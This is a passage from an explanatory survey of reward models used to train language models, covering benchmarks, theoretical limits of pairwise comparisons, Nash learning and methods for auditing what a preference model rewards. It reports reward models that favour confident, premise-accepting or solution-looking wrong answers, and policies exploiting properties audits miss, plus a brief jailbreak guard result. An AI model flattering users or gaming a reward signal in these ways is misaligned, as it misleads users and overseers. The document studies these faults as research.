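By 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on RewardBench, and further gains there no longer carried over reliably to other tests. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts, most of them from previously unpublished real conversations. For most prompts the model must pick the one good answer from four, so guessing scores 25%. One section uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether a model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

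| Judge | Kind | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Llama) | single score | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| LMUnit, 72B | written criteria | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general language model | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | single score | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | general language model | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 |

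An 8-billion-parameter model that outputs a single number led this table with 84.1, although Gemini was 12 points better at judging mathematics. The version trained with reversed pairs scored higher, at 86.5. A year later, in June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) still listed the first model's 84.1 ahead of Auto-Rubric, a system that grades by written criteria (82.3), and RM-R1, a judge that reasons in writing (71.0). The standard design was clearly competitive in both comparisons, but it is less certain whether it still is at the end of 2026, because both predate the current generation of general-purpose language models.

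### A scaling law without human comparisons

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, avoided the shortage of human comparisons by training on something else first. Their method, POLAR, teaches a network to recognise whether the same language model wrote two texts. One language model, A, continues a passage twice, and a different one, B, continues it once. The network takes A's first continuation as a reference and has to give A's second continuation a higher score than B's:

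loss = −log σ( r(A1, A2) − r(A1, B1) ).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but without human choices. Computers can produce such examples without limit, and Dou and colleagues generated 3.6 trillion tokens of them with 184 language models and training checkpoints. They used people only afterwards, to rank three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer became the reference, and the network learned to score the second-best above the worst.

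To measure scaling, they pretrained five networks of 50 million to 1 billion parameters. The loss on new examples fitted

L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425) and L = 2.4 · C^(−0.0342),

where N is the number of parameters and C the amount of computation. The fit is very close, with R² at about 0.99 for both curves. The improvement is slow. Ten times the parameters lower the loss by 9%, and ten times the computation by 8%.

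The loss also measures how well POLAR tells language models apart. After pretraining alone, the 1.8-billion-parameter version picked the answer that people preferred 66.3% of the time, compared with 65.5% for choosing the answer most similar to the reference by a standard measure of text similarity. Training on human rankings then raised POLAR's figure to 74.0%. The 7-billion-parameter version did about as well on these tests, though using it in reinforcement learning gave better results. POLAR is therefore good evidence that networks that output a score can keep improving with scale, but it offers little support for the claim that adding human comparisons has the same effect.

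POLAR also needs a reference answer for every prompt. In the reinforcement learning experiments, these came from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. That works well for improving an 8-billion-parameter model, but a developer whose own model is already the strongest would have to get references from people or select them in some other way.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Because people disagree, even a perfect preference model falls short of 100% accuracy. To see how far short, suppose that in every pair a share q of people choose the more popular answer. The perfect model always picks that answer, so it matches a randomly chosen person with probability q. Two randomly chosen people agree with each other with probability

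q² + (1 − q)².

Casper and colleagues cited rates of agreement between two annotators that ranged from 63% to 77%. At 63%, q is 0.75, so the model can be right at most 75% of the time. At 77%, the limit is 87%.

If people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on others, the limit drops to the agreement rate itself, 63% or 77%. These bounds are rough because some of Casper and colleagues' figures compare annotators with researchers rather than with each other. Even so, they show that 77.3% on the LMArena votes could be close to the best possible score or well short of it, depending on how often those voters agree.

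Disagreement also limits how far the loss can fall. When every pair splits 75 to 25, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.56, while one that guesses has 0.69. A power law would be hard to detect in such a narrow range.

Liu and colleagues measured agreement by relabelling their human-checked pairs in several ways. Annotators without language-model tools matched the original labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models alone matched 75% and 63%, and language models guided by similar human-checked examples matched 93% and 84%. Better tools and clearer instructions can evidently raise agreement, but some of it may come from shared guidelines, since the examples and the original labels followed the same protocol.

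The annotators also discarded pairs they could not rank and gave priority to objective and uncontroversial ones. This is sensible if the aim is a clean training signal, but it also removes some of the disagreement that worries critics of the single score. In early trials, Liu and colleagues found that mixing opposite preferences led models to learn superficial patterns such as text format.

### Accuracy without reasons

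Every accuracy result here comes from fixed pairs of answers, and a model can rank those correctly for the wrong reasons, as in the earlier example where the more accurate answer was always the longer one. The adversarial tests deliberately separate accuracy from such surface features by including wrong answers that are well written. WorldPM's steady gains on these tests are evidence that larger training sets weaken crude shortcuts, but the tests cover only the shortcuts their designers thought of.

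Accuracy on fixed pairs also doesn't reliably predict how well a preference model's scores work in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

In WorldPM, the largest model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, with a brief spike in the size of its updates. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and infer that the model had found a more general representation of human preferences. They may be right, but the loss curve doesn't show which properties of an answer the model now rewarded, and finding out would take a different kind of experiment.

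## The view that comparisons carry too little information

Some critics argue that comparisons leave out too much, because they don't show how strongly a person preferred an answer or who made the choice. If they are right, the problem can't be solved by more data, a larger preference model, or a model whose reasoning people can read, because a model can recover only what the comparisons record.

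### Votes without strength

Suppose three people each prefer answer X by 1 unit of benefit, and a fourth prefers answer Y by 10. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, X wins three comparisons to one, and a Bradley–Terry model scores it higher by log 3, or about 1.1. But if X were replaced with Y, the three people would lose 3 units between them and the fourth would gain 10, so Y is better by an average of 1.75 units per person. If the fourth person preferred Y by only 1 unit, X would be better by an average of 0.5 units per person, but the comparisons would be the same.

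The example assumes that one person's units of benefit are comparable with another's, which economists and philosophers have long disputed. But the problem remains even when only one person's opinion counts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two models. One fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. The other has slightly better wording on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each, so it wins two of the three comparisons.

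They prove that no algorithm can always avoid this mistake, using an example in which each of two models is better on one of two prompts. Two developers who disagree about which prompt matters more would still make the same choices when comparing answers to each prompt. The algorithm gets the same data from both developers, so it selects the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. Real training involves such trade-offs between prompts. In a DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked on 100 held-out examples, the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began.

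### How much noiseless comparisons can cost

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) worked out how bad the selected model can be. They treat a language model as a router that sends each query to one of a fixed set of circuits, which are ways of answering that the model learned before any training on preferences. Training on preferences changes only the router. A judge who makes no mistakes compares any two circuits' answers to any query, as often as the algorithm needs. Each answer has a true benefit that the judge never reveals, and the goal is to maximize the average benefit over all queries.

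In their simplest example, the model cannot tell three queries apart and must send them all to the same circuit. These benefits fit their conditions:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Query 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Query 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

Circuit A beats each of the others on two of the three queries, so the comparisons favour A. Circuit C is not the best on any query but has by far the best average. It loses to A twice by a little and beats A once by a lot, but the comparisons record only wins and losses, not their size. Comparisons would be enough to teach a router that recognised query 3 to send it to B and the other two queries to A.

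The theorem extends this failure to every pretrained model and every algorithm that learns only from comparisons. Each combination has some benefits for which the trained model does worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits. The proof divides the queries into groups that the router can barely tell apart, however it is trained. Such groups exist when queries far outnumber both the circuits and the internal categories the router sorts them into.

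The rest of the argument uses a construction from voting theory, with 100 circuits and ten equal groups of queries that each have a different favourite circuit. The comparisons don't distinguish between the ten favourites, so the algorithm must send at least one of them no more than 10% of the queries. In the construction, this neglected circuit gives its own group a benefit of 1, and no other circuit gives that group any benefit. Every circuit gives the other groups a benefit of about 0.01. Using the neglected circuit for every query would give an average benefit of about 0.11, but the algorithm gets about 0.02, nearly six times less.

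The result assumes that the router is too coarse to separate the groups, that training cannot add circuits, and that benefits vary by degree. When answers either succeed or fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest telling people to declare a tie unless one answer is clearly better. The theorem describes the worst case, in which benefits are chosen to defeat the algorithm, so it gives no estimate of how much ordinary training loses.

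Zhao and colleagues cite backtracking, in which a model goes back over its own reasoning, as evidence that the problem arises in practice. Like circuit C, backtracking hurts a little on easy problems and helps a lot on hard ones. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that did not, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them as a human annotator would. Gemini chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. But no person made these choices, and using only correct answers leaves out the cases in which backtracking helps.

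### What noise can reveal

The perfect judge's consistency is part of the problem. Real people waver, and they waver more when two answers are close, so the frequency of their choices can reveal strength. Suppose that each of the four people chooses with probability σ(k × difference in benefit), where k sets how consistently choices follow benefit:

| k | Share of choices that favour X | Answer that the comparisons favour |
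|---|---|---|
| Very large | 75% | X |
| 1 | 55% | X |
| 0.1 | 46% | Y |

When k is 0.1, the three people with mild preferences choose almost at random, while the fourth picks Y 73% of the time, so the comparisons favour the right answer. When k is 1, the fourth person picks Y almost every time, so they could hardly pick it more often if the stakes were ten times higher. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Yang (2025) studied populations like this and found that the worst case gets worse as k rises. Even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best achievable average benefit can be about k times what RLHF or DPO delivers.

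In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identify a condition under which comparisons do rank answers by average benefit. People's differences from the average must be independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, as they would if each person added ordinary random error to a shared opinion. The four people don't meet this condition because one large stake makes their differences lopsided.

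Noise in people's choices reveals how strong their preferences are only if it follows a suitable rule. Zhao and colleagues consider people who choose in proportion to benefit, so that an answer worth 0.2 beats one worth 0.1 two times in three. An answer worth 1.0 beats one worth 0.5 just as often, although the difference in benefit is five times as large. Under this rule, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of circuits, even with unlimited data. Whitfill and Slocum add that nearly everyone would choose an answer with an obvious spelling mistake corrected over the uncorrected version, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so choice frequencies would make the two improvements look equally important. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair, so a preference model has to estimate the frequency from similar pairs.

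### Asking how much better

Developers could instead ask people how strong their preferences are. Earlier researchers mostly avoided this because they expected the ratings to be noisy and inconsistent. Whitfill and Slocum had five labellers state how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. They divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation so that people who named large sums would not count for more. The labellers reported that stating an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing an answer.

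The most direct test of whether noise spoils these ratings used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could judge which model was better overall. In 401 trials, training on the amounts stated in the ratings selected the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, training on the amounts selected the preferred model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for training on comparisons. The ratings therefore contained useful information despite their noise, although comparisons alone were usually enough.

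Whitfill and Slocum also report that training on amounts cut the error on held-out pairs by 56%. This is weaker evidence, because the error measured how well each model predicted the amounts, and only one model had trained on them. When they trained a full chatbot, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighted by the stated amounts, training on amounts scored 56.7% and training on comparisons scored 52.8%. Where the answers differed mainly in style, comparisons did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. The method is meant to make this trade-off. It still relies on people's judgement, so a rater who misses an error cannot say what fixing it is worth.

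Ratings can supplement comparisons without replacing them. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a small number of strength ratings can keep the worst-case loss within a constant factor. The number of ratings grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of circuits.

### Disagreement hidden by pooling

The comparisons in the four-person example also don't show that the same person would keep losing. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but isn't in the preference model's input, such as who made the choice or which instructions they followed. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from mostly high-income users. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training removes this information from the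 answers, including those for the students who need it.

If people compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. The Borda count is also a voting rule, and voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. For instance, an annotator who wants Y to beat X can claim to prefer every other answer to X.

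*Distributional preference learning* gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the network produces a mean μ and a spread s for each answer and predicts

P(y1 preferred) = Φ( (μ1 − μ2) / √(s1² + s2²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability much as σ does. If the means are 1 apart, the probability is 0.92 when both spreads are 0.5 and 0.64 when both are 2. The spread represents disagreement, so it can remain wide even with unlimited data.

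Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, in which people judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained one network on each half and a third on all the pairs, without telling it which half each pair came from. The share of the variation in scores that the answers' text accounts for (r²) was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the combined data. We can correctly infer from the drop that something is missing from the combined data, but not what it is.

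They also used the spread to guard against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary preference model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts. A distributional model did so for 32% when they used its average score, but for 13% when they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. With the latter method, accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. This method is useful when disagreement is a sign of danger, but it would hurt the low-income students, because information that a few people need and most dislike also has a wide spread.

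### One set of weights per person

If people want different answers, a developer can also stop averaging their preferences. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the first answer leaves 49% of users dissatisfied, and giving each answer in proportion to its support leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time.

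Their network computes a set of features for each answer, and each person h has their own weights:

r_h(x, y) = w_h1 · φ1(x, y) + w_h2 · φ2(x, y) + …

All users share the features φ, which the network learns from comparisons labelled with an anonymous rater number. For a new user, only the weights need fitting, and about 30 comparisons are enough to fit them well. With personal weights, the fourth person in the example can get Y while the others get X, without anyone measuring how strongly they feel. Personal weights don't help with decisions that apply to everyone, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse.

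The method needs many different raters. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on the error for new users. With a fixed group of raters, that bound does not fall to zero, no matter how many comparisons each rater makes.

In the main experiment, the model predicted the choices of 500 new simulated users about 70% of the time after ten comparisons from each. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary preference model to the same comparisons did not improve its predictions, which suggests that the model had not learned the features needed to tell users apart from the pooled data. But the simulated users were built to choose as the method assumes, by adding up their likes and dislikes for 13 properties, such as length and the number of adverbs. In a second experiment, publicly available preference models stood in for users, and the method matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases. Neither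 experiment tested the method on the choices of individual people.

### When no ranking fits

A single score also puts answers in order, and a group's preferences may not have an order. Take three raters:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Each of the three raters is consistent, but two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

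A Bradley–Terry model would have to score A higher than B by log 2, or 0.69, to match A's two-to-one win over B, and score B higher than C by the same amount. A would then lead C by 1.39, and the model would predict that A beats C 80% of the time, when A actually wins 33%. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons. The loss is then 0.69, no better than guessing, while a model that predicted each pair separately could reach 0.64. More comparisons of the same kind would not help. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can reproduce a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

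Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore do without scores. Their preference model reads the prompt and both answers together and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. This allows cycles, but leaves no score for a policy to maximise. Instead, they look for the policy that does best against its strongest possible rival:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′) ].

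Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each write an answer and the preferred answer wins. In the example, a policy that always answers A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always answers C. A policy that gives A, B and C equally often wins half the time against any other policy.

This doesn't restore the missing information about how strong people's preferences are. Liu, Long and colleagues show that if a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, the policy will give only that answer unless there is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the four people would therefore still get X. Even so, Yang found that when people's choices are noisy, Nash learning has the best possible worst case for average benefit, with a loss factor of about k/2. For RLHF and DPO with the usual penalty, the loss can grow exponentially with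 k or have no limit, depending on which pairs people compare.

Nash learning also makes training more complicated. Each step needs a second answer to compare with the policy's own. In the version that worked best, this answer comes from a mixture of the current and starting models, so both must run for every token. Munos and colleagues' proof that their algorithm reaches the equilibrium covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, not neural networks. Selection also takes more computation, since choosing the best of 16 answers requires 16 scores from an ordinary preference model but 120 predictions if every pair is compared.

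Munos and colleagues' experiments on summarisation show a modest benefit. The pairwise model was about 78% accurate, compared with 76% for a scoring model of the same size. PaLM 2, a larger language model acting as judge, preferred the best Nash-trained policy to the RLHF policy in 60% of comparisons. They say they did not intend the experiments to show that either method is better.

### How often cycles occur

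The need for Nash learning depends partly on how common cycles are. If three raters each rank three answers at random, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. They assume that raters draw their rankings at random from a distribution in which every ordering is possible. Real people often agree, particularly when one answer is plainly wrong. A cycle among bad answers also does little harm if everyone prefers some other answer.

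Studies of related problems have found many cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranked language models by measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of a knowledge test. However, it searched many combinations of measures and models, and counted a subject if it found even one cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines cycles in the choices of language models themselves, and suggests they may come from mixing several consistent rankings, as in the three-rater example. Neither study measured cycles among human raters.

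The summarisation experiment gives a rough indication of how common cycles are in human choices. In a cycle like the one above, a pairwise model can be right 67% of the time, while a scoring model averages 50%. If cycles explained the whole two-point difference in accuracy, they would involve about one pair in eight. The true share could be lower, because giving a model both answers together may improve its accuracy for other reasons. Many preference datasets cannot be used to check this, since they contain only two answers to each prompt and a cycle needs at least three.

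## Can people find out what a trained preference model rewards?

Whatever the comparisons leave out, a developer who has trained a preference model on them needs to know what it learned to reward. Defenders of the single score think an audit can answer this from outside, so that nobody has to give up the simple design. Whether they are right depends on what the auditor wants to do:

- describe the model's average behaviour, such as a general taste for confident answers
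- explain one score, such as the gluten answer's 2.0
- guarantee that the model rewards nothing harmful

Current methods describe fairly well what a preference model rewards on average, but they explain individual scores much less reliably. A description that is true on average can still be wrong about a particular answer. No current method comes close to a guarantee, which would have to cover answers that nobody has written yet.

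### Rewriting the score as a rubric

The simplest way to describe a preference model's average behaviour is to list some properties and measure how each one affects the score, though this misses any property not on the list. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 mark the conversations in HH-RLHF for 19 features, then used a preference model's scores to fit a weight for each feature. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81, on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2.

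ARGO, which Sodhi and colleagues developed at OpenAI, doesn't need a list. It searches for a rubric that makes a language model judge answers the way the preference model does. Each round has four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, with any criteria and any scoring scheme it likes.
2. A judge, a reasoning model that stays the same throughout, applies each rubric to pairs of answers. The rubric earns a reward for how closely the judge's preferences match the preference model's.
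3. Reinforcement learning makes the first model more likely to write rubrics like the ones that did well.
4. The results go into the prompt for the next round, so that the model can build on what worked.

The search tries to find the rubric that minimises the average of

KL( P_model(y1 preferred), P_judge(y1 preferred, given the rubric) ).

This is the same KL divergence that is used to limit how far a policy moves in training, but here it measures the distance between two predictions about a pair. Suppose the preference model gives the gluten answer an 82% chance of beating the recipe. A judge's prediction of 80% adds only 0.001 to the total, while 50% adds 0.22 and 20% adds 0.89. A good rubric therefore has to reproduce the preference model's confidence as well as its choice of answer.

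The rubrics for OpenAI's two populations are quite different. The ordinary users' rubric puts relevance and usable content, such as code, lists and plans, ahead of accuracy, and describes usable content as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". According to this rubric, the model also gives higher scores to answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident, and may penalise a refusal to guess. The experts' rubric puts more weight on following instructions exactly and on not inventing facts. It marks down false claims to have done something, such as sending an email, and favours refusals of under 60 words. Some of the difference may come from the data, because the two populations judged different prompts and answers.

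Sodhi and colleagues also tried ARGO on a preference model for web pages. The rubric ranked content, layout and typography above whether the page worked, and in one pair the model gave a higher score to a better-looking page with broken buttons. The raters had compared pages for their looks, so the model had arguably learned its task well. Using its score as the only reward for a policy that builds web pages would be risky, and Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a separate signal for whether the page works.

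### The quarter that the rubric misses

On held-out pairs, rubrics for the ordinary users' preference model were about 76% accurate, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the preference model is easier to imitate because it smooths over the noise in individual choices. But the 12-point difference is hard to interpret because they don't say whether the 64% measures agreement with the preference model or with the users.

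The judge and the preference model still disagree on about one pair in four. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so the rubric gets roughly halfway from guessing to perfect imitation. Some of the disagreements are probably harmless, because when the preference model gives two answers almost the same score, even a very similar judge will often pick the lower-scoring one. Disagreement about a pair with a large score gap is more worrying, because the model is strongly rewarding something that the rubric omits or the judge cannot recognise. Sodhi and colleagues don't report how many disagreements are of each kind. An auditor with access to the preference model could find out by sorting the disagreements by score gap and reading those with the largest gaps first.

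The missing quarter matters because a policy trains on the score and can exploit properties that the rubric omits. Even where the rubric and the preference model agree, the rubric may be wrong about why the model prefers an answer. In the earlier example, where the more accurate answer was always the longer one, a rubric that covered only accuracy would agree perfectly with a model that rewarded only length. ARGO measures agreement on existing pairs but does not edit the answers to test whether the score changes.

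The judge's own preferences can also affect the scores. Early rubrics for the experts' model contained strict rules, such as one that capped the total score at 3 if an answer invented a citation. Later rubrics used percentage weights, including 30% for doing the task and 20% for accuracy. The final rubrics, which agreed best with the preference model, dropped most of the rules and weights and largely left the judge to combine the criteria. Part of the explanation was therefore in another language model instead of the readable rubric.

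ARGO therefore meets the goal of describing average behaviour, but with gaps. It learns one rubric for a whole domain, which Sodhi and colleagues consider too coarse when the domain mixes, for example, sales reports and legal documents. They also leave open whether deleting a bad criterion and training a policy on the edited rubric would remove the bad behaviour.

### Auditing the comparisons

Developers can also look for problems before they train a preference model, by examining the comparisons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* used a language model to extract written principles that would let another model reconstruct people's choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) relies less on a language model's guesses. It turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small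 network that describes each item with a few features from a larger set, then learns 32 ways the answers in a dataset tend to differ. About four apply to any given pair.

A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and puts the difference into words, for example "uses emojis". Another checks whether the description fits other pairs. Only then do people's choices come in, through the formula

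P(first answer preferred) = σ( α + β · feature + γ · difference in length ).

If β is positive, people tend to choose answers with that feature over equally long answers without it. Because the earlier steps don't use people's choices, they also show what a dataset can measure. For example, if both answers in every pair are equally polite, no number of comparisons will reveal whether people value politeness.

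Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the readable features achieved 67% of an ordinary preference model's improvement over chance. In one dataset, some annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of their explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

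The strongest preference in the LMArena votes was against refusals. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the other answer often contained harmful material. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance by 14 points, so a developer who pools the two datasets is training on conflicting preferences.

Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels of up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, and trained a preference model on the edited data. With 1,000 reversals, the model's accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its accuracy on the other sections hardly changed. This is good evidence that an incomplete audit can be useful, since this one identified a specific fault that the developer could fix and the comparisons that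 caused it.

However, we can't tell from people's choices alone what a network will learn from them. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A preference model could fit these comparisons by learning to mark down irrelevant material, or by learning to mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it. An audit of the data describes how people chose on average, so the developer still has to examine the trained model.

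### Testing the reasons for one score

To explain a score, an auditor has to show that a property of the answer raised or lowered it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test this by editing answers. They ask a small language model, the explainer, why a preference model scored one answer higher than another. Suppose the explainer's reason is that the higher-scoring answer gets to the point at once. Another language model then edits the lower-scoring answer to get to the point, which should raise its score, and edits the higher-scoring answer to be less direct, which should lower its score. The reason passes only if both scores change as expected.

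He and colleagues first train the explainer to imitate reasons written by GPT-4o. They then have it propose several reasons for each of 4,000 pairs, run both tests on the reasons, and train it by DPO to prefer those that passed. This is also preference training, but the choices come from measurements of the preference model's score instead of from people.

They evaluated the explainers on 300 new pairs with three reasons each. The best result was on FsfairX, an open preference model built on Llama 3:

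| Source of the reasons | Score rose when added | Score fell when removed | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Best trained explainer | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

On two other preference models, the best explainers passed both tests for 41.4% and 45.3% of their reasons. Training clearly helped, but more than half of the reasons still failed at least one test. The tests are also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved the score up or down at random, a reason would pass both tests about one time in four.

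A language model given one reason from the best explainer correctly guessed which answer the preference model had scored higher 91.6% of the time. So the explainer nearly always described a real difference between the answers, even when its reason failed the tests, and it usually got the direction right. But under half of those differences changed the score as expected in both edits, so a person reading the explanations would have trouble telling which ones to trust without running the tests.

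In one published example, a successful explanation revealed that a preference model was rewarding the appearance of a solution. The model scored two answers to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, both wrong, since v is −1. One gave v = 24 with worked steps and scored 4.8, while the other gave only v = 4 and scored 2.4. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. Neither edit required anyone to inspect the network.

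Even reasons that pass both tests don't account for the whole score. Two answers to a question about how many legs a MacBook has differed by 6.7 points, and the explainer attributed the gap to three properties, all of which passed. Removing these properties one at a time from the better answer lowered its score by a total of 3.3 points, half the gap. Adding them one at a time to the worse answer raised its score by a total of 12.8 points, nearly twice the gap. The effects evidently overlap or depend on the rest of the answer, so adding them up doesn't explain the 6.7-point gap.

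Changing only one trait of an answer is also hard. In another example, the question was why cattle can fly, and the weaker answer said confusingly that cattle have wings but cannot naturally fly. The editor made it more direct by adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But that sentence also makes the answer clearer about the facts, so directness may not explain the whole increase.

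He and colleagues also used the explainer to find suspected biases, then retrained three preference models on comparisons designed to remove them. FsfairX's accuracy on a benchmark of answers that exploit such biases rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. But retraining on the same number of ordinary comparisons raised it to 74.8%, so targeting the biases accounts for about 3 of the 7.6 points gained. For the other two models, it accounts for 2.5 of 8.5 points and 0.4 of 1.0.

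### Tracing the score through the network

Someone with access to the weights can try to explain a score by examining the model's internal computations. Nadaf (2026) argues in *reward-lens* that this should be easier for a preference model than for a language model that generates text. The language model assigns a probability to each of perhaps 50,000 possible next tokens, so the researcher has to choose which to explain. A preference model outputs one number, its scoring weights are fixed, and its training data already come in pairs that can be compared.

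The argument rests on how these networks are built. Each layer has two components, one that moves information between positions in the text (attention) and one that processes each position separately (an MLP). Both add their output to a running list of numbers. The score is a weighted sum of the final list, so it splits into one contribution from each component:

r = w·h₀ + Σ ( w·aₗ + w·mₗ ) + b,

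where h₀ is the list at the start, aₗ and mₗ are what the two components of layer l add to it, w is the set of scoring weights and b is a constant. Apart from a rescaling step just before the scoring layer, this is exact arithmetic. In a network with 32 layers, it produces 64 contributions that anyone can rank.

Nadaf applied this to two open models, using about 695 pairs for each. One was an earlier Skywork model that gives a single score, and the other was ArmoRM, which combines scores on 19 objectives. In both models, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 96% of pairs, which suggests that the preference forms near the end of the network.

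A further test undermines that reading. Nadaf replaced each component's output for the preferred answer with its output for the other answer and measured how much the score changed. If the largest contributors drove the score, replacing them should change it most, but the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. On one Skywork pair, the last MLP contributed 5.6 points, the most of any component, but replacing it barely changed the score, while replacing the first MLP changed it by 30.3 points.

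Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network make up for the loss of a late component, while everything downstream depends on the early ones. That is plausible, but the replacement test may have put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, since a change of 30.3 points is almost five times the average gap between two answers on such pairs. The test also used only one pair for each of three categories in each model, which is too few to estimate how often contributions are misleading.

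Another of Nadaf's experiments gives a similar reason for caution. Nadaf looked for directions in the network that correspond to concepts and pushed the Skywork model along each one. Pushing it along the confidence direction raised the score, but pushing it along the direction for hedging, which is roughly the opposite, raised the score almost as much. The directions probably represent something besides the concepts they are named after.

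Tracing therefore shows exactly how the model computes one score, but does not yet explain the score. Even with a reliable ranking of components, an auditor would still have to work out whether the last MLP responds to accuracy, tone or bullet points. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 attempt to label features inside a preference model, did not find all the features that affect the score. It also left open whether the approach works better than reading the answers that the model scores highly. Outsiders also cannot use these methods on preference models whose weights companies keep private.

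### Searching for faults

Auditors who mainly worry about harm can search for faults directly, without trying to describe everything the model does. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated such a search in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They count a property of an answer as a bias if it raises the preference model's score on average but makes a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to choose the answer.

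For each topic, the search starts with scored answers from several language models. A language model proposes properties that seem more common in the high-scoring answers. Its instructions don't mention biases, so that it won't just list the well-known ones. Other models edit answers to add or remove each property, and the search measures how the edits change the judgments of the preference model and Claude. The search keeps the properties on which the two differ most, a language model writes variations of them, and the cycle repeats.

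The target was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. One of its faults shows why repetition helps:

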